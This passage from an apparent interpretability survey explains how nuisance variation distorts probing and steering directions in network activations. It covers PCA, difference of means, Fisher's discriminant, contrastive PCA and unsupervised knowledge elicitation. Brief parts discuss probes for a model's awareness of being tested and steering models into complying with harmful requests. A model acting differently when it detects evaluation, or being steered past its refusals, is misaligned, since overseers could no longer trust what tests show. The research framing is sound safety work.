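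*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. When the researchers kept only the first two principal components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

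The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks learn easy features first, and the gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues taught the hard feature first. Another part arises because a network can combine the hard feature's four inputs through various intermediate results, which spreads the variance over several directions. When the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

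The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although the networks learned colour first. One combination of training settings produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

The hard feature had a causal effect on the network's answers despite its low variance. Adding its difference vector to the activations reversed the answers about that feature without changing those about the easy one, and this required a smaller change to the activations than reversing the answers about the easy feature did.

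Low variance is no better a guide than high variance to which components contain important concepts. An ordinary least-squares probe weights each principal component by its covariance with the target divided by its variance, so an accidental covariance of 0.001 gives a component with a variance of 0.0001 a weight of 10. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that such probes put large weights on low-variance noise when they are fitted without a penalty on weight size. Changing the activations along these noise directions should not change the network's output in the way the probe predicts.

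### A planted word that captured the search for knowledge

The most direct demonstration of a nuisance taking over comes from attempts to find out what a language model knows without using labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, complete each question with two opposite answers and record an activation for each, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. After removing the average difference between the two kinds of answer, they train a probe *p* that gives each activation a probability of being true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), minimises

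[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features other than truth would behave this way. A simpler alternative is to run PCA on the differences between *x*⁺ and *x*⁻. Centring doesn't remove the truth feature here, because the true answer is sometimes the one in *x*⁺ and sometimes the one in *x*⁻.

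Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from an arbitrary property. For any yes-or-no property *h* of the question, such as whether it contains the letter q, setting *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h* makes both terms of the loss exactly zero. The outcome therefore depends on which property the training procedure finds first.

Farquhar and colleagues then planted such a property. They used activations from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. With ordinary prompts, CCS, PCA and a clustering method all recovered the sentiment well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, or chance. PCA and clustering separated the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy. In a more realistic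 version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment.

Surprisingly, subtraction didn't remove the planted word, even though the word is the same in both members of a pair. Subtraction cancels a nuisance only to the extent that its effect is additive, and here the word changed how the network represented the answer, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" was not the same before "Banana" as before "Shed".

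Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, proposed a remedy based on this leakage. They average the two activations in each pair, which hides the answer but keeps the distraction, and cluster the pairs by these averages. Subtracting the means separately within each cluster should then remove the distraction while preserving truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried this on part of their data and report that it didn't meaningfully change their conclusions.

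Those conclusions support the findings of Farquhar and colleagues across a wider range of methods. Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair. When the feature was a character's approval, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when it was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. The loss thus depends on how strongly the model represents the irrelevant feature, which would be hard to guess from the text alone.

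The simple account doesn't explain one result from the same experiments. On that account, removing the means should also remove truth when the solutions in the training set are all correct or all wrong. PCA did get much worse when they were all correct, but when they were all wrong, it did as well as on a balanced set or better.

More capable methods have the same basic problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels a model can predict from one another. One test used pairs of poems, with a hidden rule that the better poem was the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's concept of a good poem.

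### When the nuisance is the answer

"Banana" is an easy case because nobody wants to recover it. Canavan and colleagues also tested political claims labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning, with the two labels uncorrelated. One prompt asked the model for the leaning of each claim and another asked whether the claim was correct. Every method correctly recovered leaning with the first prompt, but nearly all of them still recovered leaning with the second. Only ensembles that combined many principal components did better, which suggests that later components contained information about correctness. Leaning was the dominant variation with both prompts, so a rule that automatically removed the dominant variation would have helped with the second prompt but removed the answer to the first.

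Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to classify. A common set of examples contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, so tests differ from ordinary use in format as well. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) separates testing from format by adding conversational tests and ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes trained on the usual contrast mainly tracked format, while probes trained on data that separated format from context recovered a genuine signal of being tested.

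Whether format is a nuisance depends on the research question. It is a nuisance when testing whether a model infers the purpose of a request. But a multiple-choice layout might itself change the model's behaviour, in which case a researcher trying to predict behaviour in tests would need to keep the information about format. Similarly, massive activations interfere with a search for a sadness direction, but researchers investigating attention sinks need to study them.

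### Checking what a component contains

It helps to find out what a component tracks before deciding whether to keep it.

One way to find out what a component contains is to correlate its scores with known variables, such as vector length, token position, text length, format and topic. In the running example, PC1 scores correlate with text length at 0.99 and with sadness at 0.03, while PC2 scores correlate with sadness at 0.69. In real data, these variables may be correlated with the concept itself, in which case it is worth repeating the calculation within groups of texts that have the same length or format.

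**It helps to refit PCA without the outlying tokens.** When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so excluding the first token isn't always enough. A cutoff on vector length also catches outliers in other positions. For the models used to train a public set of Qwen dictionaries, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed about 0.8% of the activations. This suggests that there is a clear gap in length between outliers and ordinary tokens, so the exact cutoff matters little.

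One test is to feed the network inputs without content, as the study of masked-image models did with noise images. If a component responds to them as it does to real photographs, it doesn't depend on what the photographs show.

If the same separation appears in an untrained network with random weights, the input and architecture are enough to produce it, so it isn't evidence that the trained network learned the concept. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could decode their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. But the trained network used that feature for one of its outputs, so a feature that can be decoded before training isn't necessarily a nuisance.

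## Contrasts that cancel unwanted variation

PCA picks out the nuisance variation in the running example because the covariance matrix doesn't record which texts are sad. If we know which texts are sad, we can instead compute a contrast by averaging the activations of two sets of texts and subtracting one average from the other. Anything with the same average in both sets cancels, however much it varies within them. The choice of the two sets therefore determines what cancels.

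### The difference of means

The simplest contrast is the difference of means:

Δ = (mean activation of texts with the concept) − (mean activation of texts without it)

In the running example, text length and noise average to zero in both sad and non-sad texts, so Δ is exactly 2**v**. The nuisance has a hundred times the variance of the concept but does not affect Δ. By contrast, PC1 of the same data was more than 70 degrees from **v**.

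This exact result needs unlimited data and a nuisance that is independent of the concept. Suppose that sad texts are slightly longer than the others, by a fifth of the standard deviation of *n*. Then Δ becomes 2**v** + 2**u**, which lies halfway between the concept and the nuisance, 36 degrees from **v**. The nuisance is so strong that even a weak correlation with the concept pulls Δ far from **v**. Collecting more texts of the same kind won't reduce this error, because the length difference is a real property of the texts.

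A strong nuisance also increases sampling error. With 100 texts, half of them sad, the estimate of **v** has a standard error of about 1 along **u**, as large as **v** itself. With about 10,000 texts, the typical angular error falls to five or six degrees.

The difference of means also misses any effect of the concept that leaves the average unchanged. If sad texts spread more widely than others along some direction but have the same mean there, Δ has no component along it. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, try to capture such differences by multiplying activations by a large random matrix, applying a nonlinear function and taking the difference of means in the resulting space. In tests of steering models into complying with harmful requests, this raised the success rate by 6% on Gemma 2 9B and by less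 on the other models. This modest gain suggests that the ordinary means leave out something useful, but it doesn't show that differences in spread are the cause.

### Matched pairs

Matching each sad text with a non-sad text of the same length greatly reduces the sampling error. In the running example, fifty such pairs give a typical error of about six degrees, roughly the same as 9,000 unmatched texts.

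Δ doesn't depend on which examples are paired, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the group averages. The effect of length cancels because the two groups contain the same lengths, so balancing the groups as a whole would work just as well. Pairing does matter for PCA on paired differences, because the choice of partner changes the covariance matrix.

Images allow very clean matching. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated a direction for "water background" by placing each of 64 birds on both a water scene and a land scene. Each bird's species and pose cancel, so the average difference comes from the background. Matching texts is harder, because a writer can't usually make a text sad without also changing its vocabulary, rhythm and often its length.

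Matching also cancels only additive effects, so subtraction did not remove the effect of the added word in the "Banana" and "Shed" experiment. A labelled difference of means over a balanced mixture of both words would give the average of the two words' answer directions, which may not be close to either.

### Choosing what to subtract

Early work on steering often subtracted an opposite, for example the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions* (ojorgensen, 2023) pointed out that this has more than one effect. Activations in language models have a large average, the centre, which is unrelated to any particular text. If we write the two activations as "love + centre" and "hate + centre", the subtraction removes the centre but also adds "less hate". Unless love and hate are exact opposites in the network,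 the resulting vector represents two concepts.

Subtracting the centre alone avoids this. ojorgensen averaged the activations of fantasy, science fiction and sports stories at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL and looked up the vocabulary words each average pointed towards. The top words were almost the same for all three genres, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After ojorgensen subtracted the centre, the fantasy vector gave words such as "Elven" and "magical", and the science fiction vector gave "cosmic" and "interstellar". The sports vector remained muddled, with "swirling" and "clenched". Subtracting the average over stories of many genres instead, which also cancels what stories have in common, improved the sports vector, and its top words became "applause", "clinch" and "cheering". ojorgensen calls the evidence anecdotal, but these three examples illustrate how the baseline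 determines what remains after subtraction.

A researcher who wants vectors for many concepts can use all of them as the baseline. Let μ₁, …, μ_K be the mean activations for *K* concepts. Grand-mean centring subtracts their average from each:

**v**_c = μ_c − (μ₁ + … + μ_K)/*K*

This is still a difference of means. Apart from a factor of (*K* − 1)/*K*, **v**_c equals the mean for concept *c* minus the average of the other concepts' means. The subtraction cancels whatever the concepts' texts share on average, including the centre of the activations, the genre of the texts and the habits of whoever wrote them.

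Centring does not remove incidental features specific to one concept's stories. If most of the stories about fear take place at night, "night" stays in the fear vector. Using the same topics for every concept, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, helps to prevent this. The vectors also depend on which concepts are included, because each added concept changes the grand mean. If the only concepts are love and hate, the centred love vector is half of "love minus hate", which has the ambiguity that ojorgensen described.

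### Five baselines for mathematical concepts

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) compared centring with other baselines. Mathematics suits this comparison because definitions fix how its concepts are related. For example, every field is a ring, so a text about fields is also, in a sense, about rings. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts for each concept, and Gangloff recorded the activation at the last token of each text.

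The first test is whether texts about a concept score higher on its vector than all other texts do. The second is whether they score higher on the vector of the concept's parent than on that of an unrelated structure (for example, rings are the parent of fields). The results below are from layer 16 of R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

| Construction | Mean cosine between concepts | AUROC, own texts against others | AUROC, parent against unrelated |
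|---|---|---|---|
| Concept minus non-mathematical texts | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Concept minus generic mathematics | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| The same, with a general mathematics direction projected out | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Concept minus generic mathematics, with ten principal components removed | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Grand-mean centring | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

With a single baseline, all the vectors point in similar directions. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and a specific part at right angles to it, a cosine of 0.73 means the shared part is about 1.6 times as long as the specific one. As a result, a text that scores highly on one concept scores highly on nearly all of them.

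The shared part seems to be mostly a style of writing. When Gangloff steered with an uncentred vector at high strength, the output became a string of connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Steering with random directions or the general mathematics direction did not produce this. The texts about concepts evidently contain more step-by-step derivation than the generic mathematics texts, so subtracting the generic texts left this difference in style in the vectors.

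The near-zero cosine after centring is not evidence in itself, because vectors that sum to zero must be nearly orthogonal on average. The AUROCs are better evidence. Centring gave the best parent-against-unrelated score in all four models tested, between 0.90 and 0.91. Removing ten principal components scored lower than projecting out the mathematics direction in the 7B model but higher in the 32B model (0.83 against 0.76), and it left the vectors aligned in both. A plausible reason is that the leading components can miss an offset shared by all the concepts' texts, since PCA finds the directions in which texts vary most and the offset varies little between them.

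### What word counts already explain

The parent-against-unrelated score of 0.90 does not establish that the vectors capture the relation between fields and rings, because most unrelated structures are also distant. In a graph that links each structure to its direct generalisations, a parent is one step away, while an unrelated structure is usually many steps away or not connected at all. Gangloff therefore compared more distant ancestors with unrelated structures at the same distance, and the AUROC fell to between 0.49 and 0.55, which is chance. The vectors reflect how close two concepts are, but they do not reliably show which of two related concepts includes the other.

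Even the closeness may come from vocabulary. Gangloff built centred vectors in the same way from word statistics, which record how often each text uses each word and word pair and were compressed to 512 numbers. These vectors separated a concept's texts from the others with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.72–0.79 for the activations. Their scores also declined with distance in the graph, as the activation scores did. After Gangloff subtracted the part of the activation scores that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer depended on distance.

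Part of the gap in separation comes from reading only the last token. Averaging the activations over all tokens raised the score to 0.95–0.97, though averaging the input embeddings, before any network computation, already gave 0.90. Among texts with similar word-statistics scores, the activations still separated concepts at 0.59–0.64, so they contain some information beyond vocabulary. But centring can't remove vocabulary that belongs to a concept, because that vocabulary varies with the concept.

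The model contains more of the mathematical structure than these vectors do. A probe on its activations distinguished true statements, such as "ℤ is a group", from near misses, in which the object belongs only to a more general structure, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the 7B model and 0.98 in the 32B model. The same kind of probe on word counts did at best slightly better than chance.

A different contrast recovered some of this information. Gangloff asked the 7B and 32B models whether an object is an instance of a structure ("Is *x* a *c*?") and recorded the activation at the object's name, before the structure appears. The direction was the difference of means between instances and non-instances. On ordinary texts about new objects, it separated the two groups at 0.85–0.89 in the 7B model, against 0.48–0.61 for the original vectors. It still failed at least four of six tests that compared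 only two closely related objects. But the improvement shows that the original vectors missed the relation because of the texts, token position and baseline used, not because a difference of means can't express it.

### Pattern and filter

A perfectly recovered concept direction can be a poor detector. In the running example, scoring texts by their dot product with **v** gives an AUROC of only 0.67. The average scores of sad and non-sad texts differ by 2, but text length also moves activations partly along **v**, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 3.2.

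A better detector avoids the nuisance. Let Σ be the within-class covariance, meaning the covariance of the activations around their own group's mean, averaged over the two groups. A direction **w** separates the groups well if the gap between their means is large compared with the spread within them, so we maximise

(**w** · Δ)² / (**w**ᵀΣ**w**)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ**w** ∝ Δ, and therefore

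**w** ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score of any kind has a higher AUROC. In the example, Σ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so **w** is (0.003, 1.000), almost at right angles to **u**. The gap shrinks slightly, to 1.91, but the spread falls to 1.0 and the AUROC rises to 0.91. But **w** is 17 degrees away from the direction in which sadness moves the activations.

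Fel and colleagues call Δ the pattern and Σ⁻¹Δ the filter, following a distinction that Haufe and colleagues drew for brain imaging in 2014. The pattern predicts the activation from the concept, and the filter predicts the concept from the activation. The displacement and the probe in the "cat" and "happy" example differ in the same way. Multiplying the filter by Σ gives back Δ. Multiplying it by the covariance of all the activations gives the same direction, because that covariance differs from Σ only by a multiple of ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying a probe's weights by either matrix can therefore estimate the concept direction, if the probe is close to Fisher's discriminant and the covariance is known accurately enough.

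As Pham and colleagues note, the pattern and filter coincide when the within-class spread is the same in every direction. In activations, the spread differs greatly between directions. If a researcher ranked candidate directions in the running example by AUROC alone, both the filter and PC2 would easily beat the true direction.

### Probing and steering along a family of directions

In a real model, Σ has thousands of rows, and with fewer texts than dimensions it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple λ of the identity matrix:

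**w**_λ ∝ (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹Δ

This also produces a family of directions that runs from the filter to the pattern. When λ is much larger than all the variances, Σ hardly matters and **w**_λ points along Δ. In the running example the family looks like this:

| λ | Cosine with the concept direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter) | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
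| ∞ (pattern) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured both detection and steering along this family in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their concepts were the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of restaurant and business reviews. Because a strong push in any direction changes a model's output, they compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

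Detection worked best when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, with AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means, Δ. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to Δ. The best steering direction was closer to Δ than the best detection direction was in all six combinations of model and concept. When Sadeghi and Becker also varied the layer, this held in 59 of 60 combinations.

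How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best detector steered only 21–64% as strongly as Δ. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as Δ, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better than Δ. But the sentiment experiment used whole openings of reviews for detection and short prompts for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompts for both, the advantage of the intermediate direction vanished in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The best detector and the best steering direction still differed, so that finding is better supported than any particular recommendation for λ.

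A simple calculation, which assumes that only the component of a push along Δ affects the behaviour, explains most of the curve. Near the detection optimum, the cosine with Δ was 0.25–0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard, so the steering effect should be well below that of Δ. The calculation placed the steering optimum correctly in all six cases but underestimated the effect in Gemma, where Δ contained a large component that helped neither detection nor steering. A difference of means can therefore have a large irrelevant component even when it steers better than the filter.

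The two kinds of direction also have to be translated differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activation spaces on neutral text. A displacement is translated with the map from the old model to the new one, but a probe needs the transpose of the map from new to old, because it is applied to the new model's activations as if they came from the old one. Translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the new model's own probes, and translated differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The two percentages measure different things, and the maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so these results don't establish that models are more alike in how a concept is detected than in how it is changed.

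A difference of means doesn't always steer well, either. When Gangloff added a parent concept's vector while R1-Qwen-7B continued texts about the child, the parent's name rose from 0.51 to about 0.7 occurrences per 100 words, but a second model did not judge the texts to be more about the parent. On simple arithmetic prompts, the name hardly ever appeared.

Gangloff attributed the weak effect to the concept vector's small overlap with a third direction, the one that most increases the probability of the concept's name in the output. The median cosine between the two was 0.01–0.02 for mathematical concepts, and the average was 0.06–0.09 for emotions. At a cosine of 0.02, the concept vector has to be 50 times as strong to promote the name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. The displacement caused by a concept therefore differs from both the direction that best detects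 it and the direction that makes the model name it.

### From the filter through the pattern to PCA

Fel and colleagues place PCA in the same picture as the filter and the pattern. For each unit direction **w**, they take the squared correlation between the activation's position along **w** and the concept, and multiply it by a power of the variance along **w**:

*J*(**w**) = (correlation with the concept)² × (variance)^γ

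With γ = 0, the variance drops out and the best direction is the filter. With γ = 1, the best direction is the difference of means. This is because, for two equally large groups, the squared correlation is (**w** · Δ)² divided by four times the variance. Multiplying by the variance leaves (**w** · Δ)²/4, which is largest when **w** points along Δ. As γ grows further, the variance outweighs everything else and the best direction approaches PC1.

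They tested this family on Waterbirds, images made by pasting water birds and land birds onto water and land scenes. In their training images, the background always matched the bird, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background instead of the bird. To prevent this, they penalised the classifier for depending on the activation's position along an estimated background direction. They judged success by the classifier's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

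This tests the pattern, because a linear classifier with weights **r** ignores the background only if **r** is orthogonal to the displacement the background causes. In the running example, a classifier orthogonal to the filter would still have a dot product of 0.30 with **v**, so its output would still shift with sadness.

With the vision network held fixed, accuracy was lowest at the filter end of the family, at about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. Accuracy rose quickly away from the filter, stayed level for γ between 1 and 2, and fell again as the direction turned towards PC1. The nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 points better near γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means. Directions in a broad region around the pattern therefore worked better than those at either extreme, but the difference of means did not stand out among them.

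How far that region extends presumably depends on the nuisance. In the running example, γ = 2 already gives a direction halfway between **v** and **u**, because the nuisance accounts for most of the variance.

### Contrastive PCA

All the contrasts so far need a label for each text. Contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, needs only a target set, in which the concept varies, and a background set, in which the nuisances vary but the concept doesn't. For example, the target set could be an unlabelled mixture of sad and neutral texts, and the background set could be a collection known to be neutral.

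Let *S*ₜ and *S*_b be the covariance matrices of the target and background sets. We look for a unit vector **w** with high variance in the target set and low variance in the background set, and use a number α to set how heavily the background counts:

maximise **w**ᵀ*S*ₜ**w** − α **w**ᵀ*S*_b**w**

This equals **w**ᵀ(*S*ₜ − α*S*_b)**w**, so the answer is the eigenvector of *S*ₜ − α*S*_b with the largest eigenvalue. At α = 0 the method is ordinary PCA.

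In the running example, the target covariance is **vv**ᵀ + 100**uu**ᵀ + *I*. In a background set of non-sad texts, *y* is constant, and the covariance is 100**uu**ᵀ + *I*. At α = 1 the nuisance and the noise cancel, leaving **vv**ᵀ, and contrastive PCA returns **v** exactly, without a single labelled target text. But the cancellation is delicate:

| α | Cosine with the concept direction |
|---|---|
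| 0 (ordinary PCA) | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 0.96 |

At α = 0.9, a tenth of the nuisance variance remains, which is still ten times the concept's variance. The same fraction remains at α = 1 if the variance of text length is 10% lower in the background set than in the target set. Choosing α too high does much less harm here, since it only pushes the estimated direction away from the nuisance, towards a right angle with **u**.

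### The ratio form

We can avoid choosing α by maximising the ratio of the two variances:

(**w**ᵀ*S*ₜ**w**) / (**w**ᵀ*S*_b**w**)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the generalized eigenvalue problem

*S*ₜ**w** = λ*S*_b**w**

where λ is the value of the ratio, and the solution with the largest λ is the best direction. It is also what contrastive PCA returns if we set α to that largest λ. No direction has a higher ratio, so **w**ᵀ(*S*ₜ − λ*S*_b)**w** is never positive, and it reaches zero at the best direction.

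In the running example, the ratio form recovers the filter, which is the best detector, whereas contrastive PCA with the right α recovers the pattern. Substituting *S*ₜ = *S*_b + **vv**ᵀ into the eigenvalue equation gives **w** ∝ *S*_b⁻¹**v**. Because the background covariance equals the within-class covariance, this is Fisher's discriminant again, with a cosine of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.91. The ratio is less sensitive than contrastive PCA to a mismatch between the two sets, and reducing the background's length variance by 10% barely changes its result. It is unreliable along directions where the background hardly varies, because a tiny denominator can make the ratio enormous by chance. With fewer background texts than dimensions, some denominators are exactly zero, so in practice one adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to *S*_b.

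Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, used the ratio form to separate meaning from wording. They started with 1,400 sentences such as "What is the official language of France?" and, for each one, collected 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. They computed *S*ₜ from the changes in activation between the original sentences and those with a different meaning, and *S*_b from the changes between the originals and their paraphrases.

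To compare methods, they took the average activation for each of two groups of sentences and subtracted one from the other. They then computed the share of this difference's squared length that fell outside the directions a method had kept. They call this share the nuisance energy, and lower is better. For LLaMA it was:

| Layer | PCA | Contrastive PCA | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.732 | 0.032 | 0.003 |
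| 4 | 0.558 | 0.068 | 0.005 |
| 8 | 0.885 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| 12 | 0.957 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| 16 | 0.969 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

At layer 16, PCA missed 97% of the difference in meaning, contrastive PCA 1.5% and the ratio form 0.5%. But the measure favours the two contrastive methods, because they select directions along which changes of meaning move the activations, and the measure is how much of another change of meaning falls outside those directions. It doesn't penalise a method for also keeping variation due to wording, so a method that kept the whole activation space would score a perfect 0%. The PCA figures are also unstable. In another comparison in the same paper, on a single pair of groups, PCA missed 52% instead of 89% at layer 8 and 59% instead of 96% at layer 12.

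Dasgupta and colleagues obtained better evidence from an intervention. They replaced the kept part of one sentence's activation with that of another sentence and measured the change in the model's next-word predictions. In Llama 3 8B, the change was 0.04 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.36 when it had a different meaning. When they replaced the remaining part instead, the change was 0.14 for a paraphrase and 0.11 for a different meaning. The kept directions therefore depend on meaning and very little on wording, as intended. Replacing the remainder also altered the predictions, and Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that it probably still contains some meaning.

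## Projecting out the principal components of neutral text

A difference of means cancels a nuisance feature only if the two groups of texts are balanced on it, and they can't be balanced on every feature. Another way to remove nuisances is to run PCA on text without the concept and project the top components out of the difference of means. Like contrastive PCA, this method needs a background set, but it uses PCA only to choose what to remove from the direction, which still comes from a difference of means.

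### Removing the top components of word vectors

The best-known precedent comes from word vectors. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, noticed that in every set of word vectors they tested, the average vector was far from zero. Its length was between a sixth and a half of a typical word vector's. Once they had subtracted it, about ten of the 300 dimensions dominated what was left. Their procedure removes both:

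1. Subtract the average of all the word vectors from each one.
2. Run PCA on the whole vocabulary.
3. Project the first *D* components out of every vector, with *D* about a hundredth of the number of dimensions.

Removing the top components reverses the usual practice, which keeps them and discards the rest as noise. The justification is that the first two components largely track how often a word occurs. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), frequency is arguably unrelated to meaning, so vectors without it should reflect meaning better.

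Mu and Viswanath tested this on seven datasets of human judgements about how similar two words are. The rank correlation with those judgements, multiplied by 100, rose by an average of 1.0 points for word2vec word vectors and 2.4 points for GloVe word vectors. The GloVe score fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on one of the seven datasets, although they call the improvement consistent. On analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", the gain was only 0.4 points. They suspect this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, which already cancels part of the dominant components. Taking a difference of means also cancels part of them, so the projection has less to remove.

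They also distinguish their method from a similar one by Arora and colleagues, which removes the first principal component of the sentences in one dataset. In a dataset of headlines, that component may capture what news articles have in common, whereas the components of a whole vocabulary aren't tied to a topic in this way. Both methods use the same operation, but they remove different information because they run PCA on different data.

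### Cleaning 171 emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues found that scores along their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. They therefore added a cleaning step, here called neutral-text cleanup. The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Ask Claude to write 12 one-paragraph stories for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics.
2. Run the model on every story and average the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
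3. Average the results for each emotion, and subtract the mean over all the emotions.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, apply PCA to the activations, and keep the smallest number of leading components that together explain 50% of the variance.
5. Project these components out of every emotion vector.

If **p**₁, …, **p**ₖ are the neutral components, the last step replaces each emotion vector **d** with

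**d**′ = **d** − (**d** · **p**₁)**p**₁ − … − (**d** · **p**ₖ)**p**ₖ

Sofroniew and colleagues say in a note that the projection reduced some of the token-to-token fluctuation in scores, but that their qualitative findings also hold without it. The main claims about Claude therefore don't depend on this step.

Under the 50% rule, the cleanup removes one dimension if a single component explains most of the variance, but it may remove hundreds if the variance is spread evenly. In the running example, neutral texts have covariance 100**uu**ᵀ + *I*, so **u** alone explains 99% of the variance and the cleanup removes only **u**.

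Other researchers soon adopted the method, often with very different neutral sets. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used 40 neutral stories to clean 171 emotion vectors in two open models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to emotion vectors from photographs of faces as well as from stories. The cleaned vectors changed how the models interpreted the emotion in a face. But showing that the cleaning helped requires a comparison with the raw vectors, which two of the studies below provide.

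### The cost of projecting out a direction

Projecting out a direction also deletes whatever part of the concept lies along it. Split the concept direction **v** into a part along the unit vector **u** and a remainder **v**′ at right angles to it:

**v** = (**v** · **u**)**u** + **v**′

Since **v** has length 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|**v**′|² = 1 − (**v** · **u**)²

Projecting out a component removes a fraction of the squared length of the concept vector **v** equal to the squared cosine between **v** and that component. The cosine between the resulting vector **v**′ and **v** is the square root of the fraction left. If the cleanup removes several orthogonal components, the fraction removed is the sum of their squared cosines with **v**.

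In the running example, **u** and **v** have a cosine of 0.3, so the projection keeps 91% of the concept's squared length and leaves a direction with a cosine of 0.95 with **v**. If the difference of means were already exact, cleaning would only do damage. To give it something to remove, let the average of *n* be 0.2 in sad texts and −0.2 in the others, so that sad texts are a little longer. The vector for sadness, its mean minus the mean of all the texts, is then **v** + 2**u**, and its cosine with **v** is

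(1 + 2 × 0.3) / √(1 + 4 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.64

Projecting out **u** removes the added 2**u**, so it leaves the same vector as before, and the cosine with **v** rises from 0.64 to 0.95.

Now suppose that **u** and **v** have a cosine of 0.9 instead. The contaminated vector **v** + 2**u** then has a cosine of 0.95 with **v**, because the nuisance direction **u** is close to the concept direction **v**. Projecting out **u** keeps only 19% of the concept's squared length and lowers the cosine with **v** to 0.44.

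The angle θ between **u** and **v** determines how large the error must be for removal to help. A nuisance that is higher in sad texts pulls the estimate from **v** towards **u**, causing an error between 0 and θ. After the projection, the error is 90° − θ, whatever it was before. In the original example, θ is 73°, so removal helps if the estimate was more than 17° off. With a nuisance this strong, that happens when the average lengths of sad and non-sad texts differ by more than about 7% of a standard deviation. If θ is less than 45°, 90° − θ is larger than θ, the largest error the nuisance could have caused, so removal always makes the estimate worse.

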